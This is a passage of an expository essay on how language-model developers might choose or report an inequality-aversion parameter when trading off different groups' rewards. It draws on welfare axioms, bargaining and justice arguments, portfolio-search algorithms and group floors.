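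Averaging M avoids the problem with units, but it assumes that a difference of 0.1 in one person's score matters as much as the same difference in another's. It is also a utilitarian way to combine moral views. Someone who favors a high α for groups could argue that the views of the least satisfied respondents should also count for more. The developer would then need a second inequality-aversion parameter to combine opinions about the first. In this example, Q would win even with α = 4 at that second stage, but other answers could give a different result.

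Keeping the full distribution loses no information and shows that the respondents form two camps, but the developer still has to turn it into one policy. A majority vote would select P. Drawing a respondent at random would give P a 60 per cent chance and R a 40 per cent chance. This gives the minority view some chance, but it could produce a model that three of the five respondents like least. Neither method would select Q, the second choice of all five.

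With each method, the developer must also decide whose answers count. Layard and Oparina found lower inequality aversion among people who were more satisfied with their own lives, and members of a well-served group might likewise favor a low α. Suppose group A is four times as large as B, everyone in A wants an α of 0.2, and everyone in B wants 3. The median across all individuals is 0.2, which selects P, the policy that serves B worst. Averaging the two groups' values equally gives 1.6, which selects Q. The developer would therefore have to decide how much influence a minority should have on the answer before using that answer to set the minority's weight. Asking people before they know which group they belong to could reduce self-interest, but users usually know how well a model serves them.

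### No elicited value in training so far

No language-model training run appears to have used a value of α elicited from the people affected, although an unpublished or little-known example may exist. In one of the most recent papers, Ding and colleagues chose their own values, and *When to Ask a Question* includes no procedure for choosing one. Bakker and colleagues came closest, but their participants rated only their own agreement with each statement, not how the system should trade one person's agreement against another's.

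## Do ethical arguments or axioms single out one value?

Axioms narrow the choice to a family of formulas but leave α open, so they don't settle the disagreement about it among the people affected. The best-known arguments for 0 (utilitarian), 1 (Nash) and infinity (maximin) all depend on disputed premises about how to measure utility or how to treat risk.

### The axioms behind the two families

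An axiom here is a condition on how a rule ranks lists of group utilities. Seven such axioms matter for the isoelastic and exponential families.

| Axiom | Condition | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising one group's utility and leaving the rest alone makes a policy better | Every group's benefit counts |
| Symmetry | Swapping two groups' utilities makes no difference | No group matters more because of who it is |
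| Continuity | Tiny changes in utility cannot make the ranking jump | Small errors should have small effects |
| Independence of unconcerned groups | A group with the same utility under two policies does not affect which ranks higher | Groups with nothing at stake get no say |
| Transfer principle | Moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off group, with no loss and without reversing their positions, is an improvement | An even split of the same total is better |
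| Scale independence | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number does not change the ranking | The unit is arbitrary |
| Translation independence | Adding the same constant to all utilities does not change the ranking | The zero point is arbitrary |

With three or more groups, the first four axioms imply that the rule adds up some increasing function g of each group's utility, W = Σ g(u_i). A group's weight is then the slope g′(u). The transfer principle requires this slope to fall as utility rises.

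Scale independence and translation independence each determine how the marginal weight g′(u) falls as utility rises. Under scale independence, the relative weight g′(u_A)/g′(u_B) must stay the same when both utilities are multiplied by the same positive number, so it can depend only on their ratio. Only power functions satisfy this, which gives g′(u) = u^(−α) and the isoelastic family. Under translation independence, the relative weight must stay the same when the same constant is added to both utilities, so it can depend only on their difference. This gives g′(u) = exp(−ku) and the exponential family. Park and colleagues choose translation independence but allow a different constant to be added to each group's utility. That stronger condition would leave only the utilitarian rule, so their family requires the same constant for every group.

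Neither scale independence nor translation independence alone determines α or k. Pardeshi and colleagues use axioms of this kind to justify the power-mean family, but treat its exponent as an unknown to be learned from decisions. A rule can satisfy both axioms only if its weights never change, which means α = 0. Such a rule fails the transfer principle, because a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one makes no difference to it. So if a developer's rewards have no natural unit and no natural zero, no rule can be independent of both choices and still favor equality.

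This result depends heavily on independence of unconcerned groups. With only two groups, that axiom adds nothing to monotonicity, and the rank-based rule that doubles the lower utility and adds the higher one satisfies all seven axioms. With three groups, the rule gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 from lowest to highest utility. Suppose a third group, C, has the same utility under policies P (0.90, 0.30) and R (0.52, 0.50) from the worked example. The rule ranks R above P if C's utility is 0.10, but P above R if it is 1.00, even though the choice doesn't affect C. Someone who thinks a group's place in the whole distribution matters may accept this and reject the axiom.

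Maximin also does not satisfy all the axioms, even though it is the limit of both families. Raising group A's utility from 0.90 to 1.00 under policy P leaves the lowest utility at 0.30, so maximin fails monotonicity.

### Stronger transfer principles

The transfer principle requires only that the inequality-aversion parameter α be positive. Values of 0.01 and 1,000 both satisfy it, because the principle covers only transfers without loss, while the size of α determines how much loss is acceptable.

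Some economists have therefore proposed principles that allow for losses. *Transfer principles and inequality aversion, with an application to optimal growth* (2001) studies two such principles for proportional transfers. Under the first, a transfer is an improvement if a better-off group loses some percentage of its utility and a worse-off group gains the same percentage of its own, as long as their positions do not reverse. For example, if A has 0.55 and B has 0.45, a 10 per cent transfer leaves both with 0.495 and reduces the total by 0.01. At α = 2, the sum of reciprocals is 4.04 before and after, so the transfer makes no difference, and it counts as an improvement only if α is higher.

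The second principle measures the percentages against what each group has after the transfer, which makes the loss smaller. Starting from policy P, a 10 per cent transfer under this principle takes A from 0.90 to 0.818 and B from 0.30 to 0.333. The product rises from 0.270 to 0.273, so the transfer is an improvement under Nash welfare.

Dubois (2016), in *A note on the normative content of the Atkinson inequality aversion parameter*, proves in general that the isoelastic function satisfies the first principle exactly when α is greater than 2, and the second exactly when α is at least 1. No finite α satisfies a still stronger condition that the economist Peter Hammond proposed in the 1970s, under which any gain to a worse-off person justifies any loss to a better-off person who stays ahead.

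These principles produce numbers, but each already assumes how much loss is acceptable. Someone who is unsure whether A should give up 0.082 so that B can gain 0.033 has no reason to accept an axiom that requires it.

### Harsanyi's argument for the utilitarian rule

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for α = 0 in the 1950s. In the first, an impartial judge evaluates policies as if the judge had an equal chance of being anyone affected. According to the standard theory of rational choice, a person facing a risk should maximize expected utility. Because the judge is equally likely to be each person, expected utility equals the average utility across everyone affected, so the judge should choose the policy with the highest total utility.

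The second argument, from 1955, does not use an imaginary judge. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights are equal if society treats people impartially.

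Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that the result depends on what "utility" means. In Harsanyi's theorem, it is a number constructed so that a person's choices between gambles maximize its expected value, and it need not measure how well off the person is. Suppose the figures in the worked example do measure how well the model serves each group. A judge who dislikes risk might value each position at ln u, so that an equal chance of 0.90 or 0.30, the two positions in P, is only as good as 0.52 for certain. Adding up this judge's utilities gives Nash welfare and selects Q (0.75, 0.42). A judge who thinks the same gamble is worth 0.60 selects P. Both judges follow Harsanyi's argument, and varying the judge's attitude to risk can produce any α.

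In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber build on Harsanyi's approach and also identify measuring and comparing utilities as a key difficulty in applying it. They propose normalizing utilities so that a transfer from a rich person to a poor one always raises the total. Their rule still sums utilities, so much of the ethical disagreement about α can reappear as disagreement about how to normalize them.

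Learned rewards do not show how annotators view risk, because annotators usually choose between two definite responses rather than gambles. Yet when a developer averages a group's rewards over many responses, an equal chance of a reward of 0 or 1 counts the same as a certain 0.5. This applies Harsanyi's assumption about risk within each group before α has any effect.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society should follow expected utility theory. Suppose one option gives group A a utility of 1 and group B a utility of 0, and another tosses a coin to decide which group gets the 1. The expected total is the same, so the utilitarian rule ranks the options equally, although only the coin toss gives B a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that one group ends up with nothing in either case. The objection therefore depends on whether fairness concerns people's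 chances or only what they finally receive.

### Nash's argument and the unit of reward

John Nash's argument, from 1950, is about bargaining. Two parties must agree on an option, or each gets a known fallback outcome. Nash set four conditions for a solution:

- No other option is better for both parties.
- If the parties' situations are identical, they gain equally.
- Changing the unit or the zero point of one party's utility does not change the choice.
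- Removing options that were not chosen does not change the choice.

Only choosing the option with the highest product of gains over the fallback meets all four conditions. We can choose units in which this option gives each party a gain of 1. If mixtures of options are also available, no option can have gains that sum to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with the chosen option would raise the product above 1. If we then add every pair of gains that sums to 2 or less, the larger set is symmetric between the parties, so the first two conditions require a gain of 1 for each. Removing the added options does not change the choice.

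The third condition matters most for learned rewards, which may lack a common unit across groups. Among isoelastic functions, only Nash welfare keeps its ranking when one group's utility is rescaled. For the proof, multiply group B's utility under every policy by a positive number c. At α = 1, B's term becomes

ln(c·u_B) = ln c + ln u_B

so every policy's score rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. At any other α, the rescaling multiplies B's term by c^(1−α).

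Take two policies with equal scores, X and Y, where A's term is higher by d under X and B's term is higher by d under Y. After the rescaling, X's score minus Y's is

d · (1 − c^(1−α))

which is zero only if c = 1. The tie has become a strict preference. If the policy that now wins had started very slightly behind, the rescaling would have reversed the ranking.

The next table shows which policy each rule selects in the worked example when a developer multiplies B's utilities and leaves A's alone.

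| B's utilities multiplied by | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | Q | Q | Q |
| 10 | R | Q | P | P |

Doubling B's utilities moves the utilitarian choice from P to Q. Multiplying them by ten moves it to R, with totals of 3.90 for P, 4.95 for Q and 5.52 for R. At that scale A is worse off than B under every policy, so maximin moves in the opposite direction and selects P, the policy that serves B worst. The Nash choice is Q in every row.

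This property, which Zhong and colleagues cite in favor of Nash welfare, is a good reason to prefer α = 1 when differences in unit are meaningless. But if the model matters much more to one group, because its members use it for medical questions and the others use it for jokes, that group's larger numbers reflect a real difference in stakes that Nash welfare ignores. The property is also no longer a reason to prefer α = 1 if the developer has already put the groups on a common scale.

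Nash welfare still requires a zero point for each group. Adding 0.5 to B's utilities alone changes the products to 0.72 for P, 0.69 for Q and 0.52 for R, so the Nash choice becomes P. Subtracting 0.25 instead gives 0.045, 0.128 and 0.130, so the Nash choice becomes R. The utilitarian choice is P in both cases. Zhong and colleagues note that the utilitarian rule is the only member of the family whose choice is unaffected by shifting each group's zero separately. Choosing α = 1 therefore removes the need for a common unit, and choosing α = 0 removes the need for a zero, but no α does both.

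In bargaining, each group's utility is measured from its fallback, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. This is a sensible way to predict what two parties would agree to, but a questionable standard of fairness. A group with no good alternative to the shared model has a low fallback, so its gains look large and it gets less weight. Adding 0.5 to B's utilities has the same effect as lowering its fallback by 0.5, and it leads to the policy that B likes least.

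### Rawls's argument for maximin

John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own position, but reached a different answer from Harsanyi's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people behind a veil of ignorance have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, so they cannot calculate expected utility and should instead make the worst position as good as possible. He thought this caution reasonable when three conditions hold: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes.

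A shared model meets these conditions only in part. Developers often have estimates of each group's size, and so of the chance of belonging to it. Utility above the minimum also has value by definition. The risk of an intolerable outcome is more relevant, because a model might give one group dangerous advice or contemptuous replies. Rawls was also writing about a society's basic institutions and about goods such as income and opportunity, not utility, so applying his principle to reward scores requires a further argument.

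The main objection to maximin, that a tiny gain to the worst-off outweighs any loss to others, is even stronger with many groups than with two. Suppose one policy gives 99 groups a utility of 0.90 and one group 0.30, while another gives all 100 groups 0.301. Maximin selects the second policy, which raises the worst-off group's utility by 0.001 but reduces everyone else's by two-thirds. The isoelastic formula with equal weights would select it only if α exceeded about 1,385. Even someone with an α of 10 or 30, which is above most survey estimates for income, would reject the trade.

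Harsanyi made the same point about individuals, arguing that a person who always guarded against the worst case could never cross a road, since crossing carries some risk of death. Rawls answered that his principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities, because in a just society, large gains to the better-off would not normally depend on small losses to the worst-off. A developer cannot rely on that reply, because an optimizer may well find policies that involve such extreme trade-offs.

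### Inequality aversion that depends on welfare

The arguments so far are meant to find one value of α for every situation. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, question that aim using the example of triage, the rules for deciding which patients to treat first. Hospitals often give priority to the sickest patients in normal times, but in a disaster or pandemic they may switch to those most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic, for instance, made saving the most lives the primary goal when allocating scarce ventilators.

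A constant α cannot reproduce that switch in a simple model of ventilator allocation. Suppose a ventilator multiplies any patient's chance of survival, p, by the same number γ. Under the isoelastic formula, treating the patient adds

p^(1−α) · (γ^(1−α) − 1) / (1−α)

to welfare. If α is below 1, this gain is larger for stronger patients, and if α is above 1, it is larger for weaker ones. The number of ventilators does not appear in the expression, so a shortage never changes who has priority.

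Echenique and colleagues replace scale independence with a weaker axiom called increasing inequality aversion. If society prefers an unequal outcome to one in which everyone has the same utility, the axiom requires it to keep that preference when all the utilities in both outcomes shrink by the same proportion. Society need not keep the preference when the utilities grow by the same proportion, so it can accept inequality when everyone is badly off and reject the same proportional inequality when everyone is well off.

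They combine this axiom with monotonicity, continuity and two conditions on mixtures. If two outcomes are both better than some equal outcome, any mixture of the two must also be better than it (convexity). If an unequal outcome is exactly as good as an equal one, a mixture of those two must be exactly as good as either (mixing invariance). These axioms hold if and only if welfare v satisfies

v = the lowest value of Σ π_i·u_i for any weights π in the set Π(v)

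where the weights add up to 1 and the set Π(v) grows, or at least never shrinks, as v rises. If the set contains only equal weights, the rule is utilitarian. If it contains all possible weights, the lowest value puts everything on the worst-off group, which is maximin.

Welfare appears on both sides of the equation because the rule depends on the level of welfare and the level depends on the rule. Without this consistency requirement, a rule can contradict itself. Suppose one ventilator would double a weak patient's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 or a strong patient's from 0.5 to 1. A hospital plans to be utilitarian if welfare is below 0.4 and to use maximin otherwise. The utilitarian rule treats the strong patient and gives an average of 0.55, which is above 0.4, so the hospital should have used maximin. But maximin treats the weak patient and gives a minimum of 0.2, which is below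 0.4, so the hospital should have been utilitarian.

The simplest consistent version mixes the average and the minimum, with the minimum's share of the mixture equal to v itself. Solving for v gives

v = average / (1 + average − minimum)

This formula selects different policies in the worked example as all utilities shrink together.

| Utilities | P | Q | R | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.462 | 0.502 | 0.505 | R |
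| Halved | 0.261 | 0.270 | 0.254 | Q |
| Divided by ten | 0.0583 | 0.0576 | 0.0509 | P |

Any isoelastic function would make the same choice in all three rows.

Echenique and colleagues apply this version to a large population of weak and strong patients with the same survival chances as above. They prove that the best plan always treats either as many weak patients as possible first or as many strong ones. If there are k ventilators per patient, and k lies between 1/7 and 7/9, the weak have priority until their share of the population reaches (1 + k)/8, when priority switches to the strong. With 60 ventilators for every 100 patients, the switch happens at 20 per cent. If there are too few ventilators to treat all the weak patients, the strong always have priority, because some weak patients go untreated under either plan and the minimum stays at 0.1.

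In other cases, concern for the worst-off seems to rise in hard times. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students. In 2021, a US pandemic relief law barred states from cutting spending per pupil in high-poverty schools faster than elsewhere. Echenique and colleagues therefore also characterize the opposite axiom, decreasing inequality aversion. In their example, someone prefers two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, but prefers incomes of $190,000 and $50,000 to two incomes of $100,000. The second choice doubles every income in the first, so no constant value of the parameter fits both preferences.

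An extreme version of decreasing aversion uses maximin until every group reaches a floor, then maximizes the average. In the worked example, this rule selects P with a floor of 0.25, Q with a floor of 0.40 and R with a floor of 0.45. The rule captures Rawls's worry about intolerable outcomes without accepting unlimited sacrifices for small gains above the floor.

If either axiom is right for some decisions, no constant α is right for all of them. But the mathematics does not determine which axiom suits a language model, and a developer who adopted one would have to choose how fast aversion changes with welfare, which is harder than choosing a number. The absolute level of utility would also have to be meaningful. It is for survival probabilities, but dividing every learned reward by ten may only change the units, and in the table above doing so changes the choice from R to P.

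## Should developers report one value or a range of policies?

A developer who cannot defend a single value of α could find the best policies for the whole range from 0 to infinity and publish what each one does for every group. In the worked example, P (0.90, 0.30) is best when α is below 0.27, Q (0.75, 0.42) is best between 0.27 and 3.48, and R (0.52, 0.50) is best above 3.48. Somebody would still have to choose one of the three, but they could compare outcomes for groups instead of exponents. Kim and colleagues give a method for building such a list when there are too many possible policies to compare one by one.

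### The welfare frontier and the Pareto front

The policies that are best for some value of α form the welfare frontier, which is usually smaller than the Pareto front. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. Suppose the developer could also train S (1.00, 0.15) and T (0.80, 0.34). Both are on the Pareto front, because every other policy is worse than S for some group and worse than T for some group. But neither is on the welfare frontier. With two groups, a policy with a higher total and a higher minimum than another scores higher at every α, and P has both advantages over S, as Q does over T.

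Kim and colleagues object that the Pareto front is typically too large to compute and gives decision-makers no guidance on how to weigh one group against another. However, the Pareto front doesn't require utilities to be comparable across groups. If a developer rescales one group's rewards or moves their zero point, every policy on the Pareto front remains on it, while the welfare frontier can change. For example, policy R dropped off the welfare frontier when utility was measured as the gain over a reference model.

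The distinction between reporting one value and reporting a range of policies disappears when one policy is best for every group, because the Pareto front is then a single point (*Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, 2025).

### Searching for a portfolio

A welfare frontier can contain many nearly tied policies, and a portfolio leaves some of them out. For every α, the portfolio must contain a policy whose score M is at least a fraction c of the best achievable score. (Kim and colleagues write this fraction as α.) In the worked example, R alone is enough at c = 0.85. The developer needs R and either P or Q at c = 0.90, and all three policies at c = 0.98.

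The search relies on the fact that a policy's M never rises as α rises, because a higher α moves the score from the average towards the minimum. The best achievable score, M*, never rises either. Suppose policy π is best at some high value h, and the developer wants to know whether it is also good enough at every value down to a lower one, l. Over that interval, π has its lowest score at h, and M* is highest at l. So if

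M(π, h) ≥ c · M*(l)

then π is good enough everywhere in between. One comparison covers infinitely many values of α.

The algorithm works down from a high α to zero:

1. Find the best policy for the starting value and put it in the portfolio.
2. Test whether that policy is good enough all the way to α = 0. If so, stop.
3. If not, try the midpoint of the interval. If the policy scores at least √c times the best achievable there, continue in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. Repeat until the lower end of the interval passes the test with c.
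4. Add the best policy for that lower end and return to step 2.

The starting value has to be high enough for its best policy to cover everything above it, including maximin. Kim and colleagues work with p = 1 − α. Let p = −q with q above zero, let N be the number of groups, and let m be the lowest utility. The average of u_i^(−q) is at least m^(−q)/N, because the worst-off group contributes that much by itself. Raising both sides to the power −1/q reverses the inequality, so

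m ≤ M ≤ N^(1/q) · m

The score therefore exceeds the minimum by a factor of at most N^(1/q), which is no more than 1/c once q reaches ln N / ln(1/c). The search can start at

p = −ln N / ln(1/c)

since the best policy there guarantees the worst-off group at least c times the best score achievable at any higher α. For two groups and c = 0.9, this is p ≈ −6.6, or α ≈ 7.6. For 12 groups, α is about 24.6.

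In the worked example with c = 0.9, R is best at α = 7.6, with a score of 0.509. The requirement at α = 0 is 0.9 × 0.600 = 0.540, so R cannot cover the whole range. R is still best at the first midpoint, 3.8. At the next midpoint, 1.9, Q is best, with a score of 0.541. R is good enough down to 1.9, and the search adds Q to the portfolio. Q's score is just above the requirement at α = 0, so the search ends with R and Q.

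Each new policy, except possibly the last, raises the best achievable score by a factor of at least 1/√c. The total rise cannot exceed κ, the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. The size of the portfolio is therefore at most proportional to

ln κ / ln(1/c)

whatever the number of groups. With rewards from 0.30 to 0.90 and c = 0.9, the proof allows roughly 20 policies, although two were enough.

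Both c and κ depend on the constant a developer adds to the rewards. Adding 0.5 lowers κ from 3 to 1.75 and brings R to within 8 per cent of the best total at α = 0. R alone then becomes a valid portfolio at c = 0.9, even though it serves group A no better than before.

### Three experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems, none of which involved a language model. In the first, a taxi driver on a small grid divides time among four routes. In the second, an aid agency allocates resources to 12 clusters of neighborhoods after a natural disaster. The third, which Verma and colleagues had also studied, is ARMMAN's problem of choosing which mothers to phone, here with 200 candidate policies. The table gives the worst ratio, across a grid of α values, of the portfolio's best score to the best achievable score.

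| Policies in portfolio | Disaster relief | Healthcare | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | – |
| 7 | – | 1.000 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 |

Choosing the values of α at random worked less well. Three policies obtained that way reached only 0.65 in the taxi problem, and five reached 0.889 in the disaster problem.

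In the taxi experiment, a set of eight policies did worse than a set of three and missed its target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies. The guarantee assumes that each policy is the best for its α, which is doubtful for language models. In *APPA*'s experiments, for instance, training on the plain average often failed to produce the highest average.

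In the healthcare problem, a target of c = 0.60 produced three policies that affected mothers of different ages and levels of education differently. Two policies scored equally well on M, and one already reached 0.924, but a health worker might care a great deal about which mothers gain. The fraction c limits the loss of welfare but not how any particular group fares. At c = 0.85, the portfolio in the worked example can consist of R alone, which gives group A 0.52, whereas P would give it 0.90. A developer who sets c too low may therefore leave out options that people disagree about.

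Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can lead to dramatically different policies. In the worked example, raising α from 3.4 to 3.6 replaces Q with R and leaves group A 0.23 worse off. The welfare score hardly moves because the two policies tie at α = 3.48, so a developer who tracked only that score would miss the switch. Kim and colleagues prove that the loss from keeping the old policy after a change in p is at most proportional to the size of the change.

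### What to put in the report

The group utilities are the most important part of the report, because people can judge them without understanding the formula. The switch points are the next most important, and the report should indicate how certain they are. For example, a developer might know every utility exactly except group B's under Q, which could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.44.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Best when α is | Best despite the uncertainty when α is |
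|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | below 0.27 | below 0.09 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.42 (± 0.02) | 0.27 to 3.48 | 0.47 to 2.51 |
| R | 0.52 | 0.50 | above 3.48 | above 4.94 |

An error of 0.02 in one number moves the second switch point up by more than 1 or down by almost 1. Someone using an α of 1 or 2 can still be confident in Q, but someone using 3.27, the mean from the Ontario income survey, cannot tell whether to choose Q or R.

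Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, show how to calculate such margins when each group's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. The margin for a policy is small if annotators have compared many responses like the ones it produces, and large otherwise. The margins hold for all policies at once, including those the developer picked after looking at the data. This matters for a frontier because reward models tend to overestimate the scores of the policies they rate highest. The calculation doesn't automatically extend to reward models that learn their own features. A developer with such a model could refit it several times on different samples of annotators and see how far the switch points move.

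The report should also state the groups, their weights and the scale of the rewards, since each can move a switch point as much as an error in the data can. Ding and colleagues found that α made little difference when they used it to decide which preference labels to buy. A developer with a similar result could publish a short report with one policy and the evidence that the others were nearly identical.

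### The cost of training several models

Developers need to fit the groups' reward models only once, but they have to repeat the final stage of training for every α they examine. In the healthcare experiment, the algorithm needed 15 searches for the best policy to build a portfolio of three, and 69 to build a portfolio of seven. In the taxi problem, it needed 144 searches to build a portfolio of ten. Each search took little compute because Kim and colleagues chose from policies they had already trained. The same procedure could require a prohibitive amount of compute if every search meant training a new language model.

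They also offer a method that uses a fixed number of searches. It finds the best policies for a high starting α and for α = 0, then looks for the interval where the existing policies seem to do worst and tries its midpoint. With seven searches, it reached 0.990 in the healthcare problem. In the taxi problem, it reached 0.92 with ten searches, compared with 0.99 for the full method. For policies P, Q and R, the first four values of α it tries are the four that the full search used, but it also keeps P. The full search trained P too, to find the best score at α = 0, but then left it out. Developers may as well report any policy they have already trained.

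Starting each training run from the policy for a nearby α could save more compute. Kim and colleagues' bound supports this, since that policy already scores close to the best possible at the new α. The saving would probably be smaller near a switch point, where the best policies for nearby values of α can behave very differently.

The option that takes the least compute is to choose among existing models, such as versions saved during training or trained with different group weights. The developer measures each group's utility once per model and can then calculate every score and switch point on a laptop. The frontier covers only those candidates, so it may be missing a better policy.

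Latham and Moharrami's work suggests another shortcut. If r₁ and r₂ are two groups' rewards and λ is the weight on the second, the best policy chooses a response with a probability proportional to

π₀ · exp((r₁ + λ·r₂)/η)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving that response and η sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer could draw, say, 100 responses to each prompt from the starting model and reweight them for many values of λ without any training. The resulting group utilities would show roughly where the frontier bends. A trained model can write responses that are unlikely to appear among 100 samples, so the developer should recalculate the switch points for the models that go into the report.

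### Objections to a menu

The developer usually has to deploy one model, even after reporting a range of policies. But people can agree on a policy without agreeing on α. Everyone whose α lies between 0.47 and 2.51 can accept Q, even with the uncertainty about group B, and stakeholders who disagree more sharply may still share a second choice. If several organizations use the model, each could select its own version. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) proposes learning a set of fair policies because a policy trained for one set of user preferences fails to generalize to others.

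A developer could also deploy a mixture by sending each conversation at random to one of two models. If people judge the system by each group's average, some mixture of Q and R is better than either policy alone for any α between about 1.8 and 27. At α = 3, the best mixture sends 44 per cent of conversations to R and gives the groups 0.65 and 0.46. Using mixtures replaces the sudden switch at α = 3.48 with a gradual change. However, mixing makes the product less predictable and has no advantage for someone who judges each conversation separately.

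A more serious worry is that a menu can hide who made the choice. A company that states a value of α gives critics a specific value to dispute, but one that publishes three policies can call them all reasonable and never explain why it deployed P. It can also influence the outcome by deciding which models, groups and values of c go into the menu. Developers can address this by naming who chose the policy, their reasons and the alternatives they rejected. Deploying P instead of Q means refusing to let group A lose 0.15 so that group B can gain 0.12. Without the menu, the public would not know that Q had been available or that the company had made this trade-off.

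Looking at the results first also makes it easy to rationalize a choice. A developer that earns most of its revenue from group A could pick P and then announce that an α of 0.2 reflects its values. Committing to a range in advance would prevent this. For example, a commitment to keep α between 0.5 and 3 would rule out P.

However, few people can foresee what an exponent implies, so an early commitment may be a poor guide to what they believe. Someone who favored α = 4 in the abstract might reasonably reconsider on learning that group A would lose 0.23 so that group B could gain 0.08. A developer could therefore publish the initial range before training and explain any later departure from it. The developer could also check the revised value by applying it to other decisions, since a value invented to justify P will often give unwelcome answers elsewhere.

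### Guaranteeing each group a minimum

Another approach replaces α with a floor. Latham and Moharrami maximize a target population's utility, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, while requiring a protected group's average reward to reach a set minimum. If A is the target population and B the protected group, a floor above 0.30 and up to 0.42 selects Q, and a floor above 0.42 and up to 0.50 selects R. No policy meets a floor above 0.50.

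The developer must now justify the floor instead of α. This may be easier when an outside standard exists, such as a maximum error rate for medical advice. But a floor, like α, means little until the reward's zero point is fixed. Latham and Moharrami note that a minimum gain over the starting model would avoid this problem, although it is a different requirement.

A floor also implies a value of α. To meet it, the algorithm gives the protected group's reward a weight λ, which the leaky-bucket rule converts into

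α = ln λ / ln(u_A/u_B)

If λ were 2 at Q's utilities, the implied α would be about 1.2. A developer who prefers floors can report this α too, so others can compare it with surveys or earlier projects.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares each group with its own best outcome instead of a common floor. The paper considers lotteries over responses to a single prompt, in which each candidate response has some probability of being shown. A group's distortion is the average utility it would get from the best single lottery for that group, divided by the average utility it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as if the developer had chosen one lottery just for its members.

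Their method keeps a lottery for every group and combines those of the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it adjusts the lotteries of those groups. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most

(b/2) · (exp(b) + 1) / (exp(b) − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. The limit is 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.07 at b = 4. More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because they reveal less about how strongly people prefer one response. The data requirement grows only slowly with the number of groups, but a group half as large needs about twice as many users in the whole sample for the same accuracy.

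In one experiment, Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Under their method, the worst-served of six overlapping groups had an average distortion of 1.08. The figure was 1.28 under a method that learned one lottery for everyone, which was worse than the 1.12 from serving the coffees at random. In a second experiment, a language model playing different personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The figures were 1.07 for their method, 1.36 for the single lottery and 1.74 for random choice.

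These results depend on the developer being able to give different groups different policies. If A could have policy P and B could have policy R, both groups would get their best available outcome and the developer would not need α. With one shared policy, the distortions for A and B are 1.00 and 1.67 under P, 1.20 and 1.19 under Q, and 1.73 and 1.00 under R. No policy brings both close to 1. Minimizing the larger distortion selects Q, but this is the maximin rule applied to each group's utility as a share of its best available utility. Brodkey and colleagues' approach therefore reduces the number of cases in which α matters but does not resolve the remaining conflicts.

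### Averaging over values of α

A developer who is unsure about α could assign probabilities to different values and choose the policy with the highest average M. With equal probabilities for 0, 1, 2, 4 and infinity, the averages are 0.449 for P, 0.521 for Q and 0.508 for R, so the developer would choose Q. With half the probability on 0 and half on infinity, R has the highest average, at 0.505, and the next highest is 0.503. This method replaces one disputed number with a whole distribution, and a small probability of maximin can have a large influence on the choice.

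A developer can also choose without probabilities, by comparing how far each policy falls below the best score in its worst case. R always achieves at least 85 per cent of the best score, Q at least 84 per cent and P at least 60 per cent, so R is narrowly the best choice. If the developer rules out values of α above 10, Q's worst case improves to 89 per cent and Q becomes the best choice. The objections to maximin support excluding extreme values of α, and doing so matters more here than the exact value chosen within the remaining range.

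Whether one policy can do well across the whole range of inequality aversion depends on the problem. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2023) studies portfolios of solutions for problems such as scheduling and routing. It also gives a general method for finding a single solution that comes within a known factor of the best across a large class of fairness objectives.

*Optimal Voting* studies voting rules that award points by rank and finds that the best points depend on α. Each rank should earn the expected isoelastic value, at that α, of the option a voter puts there. For example, suppose there are three options with utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and first place earns 1 point and last place earns 0. Second place should then earn 0.5 points at α = 0 and 0.67 at α = 1. As α grows, the best rule comes closer to giving the same number of points to every option except a voter's last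 choice, at least when utilities stay well above zero. In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, no standard rule was close to the best in every setting.

In one exception, voters and options were positioned in a cube, and a voter's utility for an option fell with the distance between them. The Borda rule, which gives equally spaced scores to each voter's ranked options, was then close to the best at every α tested. A developer whose users' preferences had this structure might be able to ignore α, but would have to check that the result held in their case.

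*Optimal Voting* also proves that, among rules that draw the winner at random in proportion to points, the best at every α is to pick a voter at random and select that person's favorite option. This result applies when voters' utilities are independent and no option is favored in advance. The rule's welfare gains were much lower than those of the deterministic rules, so a rule that is best at every α within a limited class can still be a poor choice.
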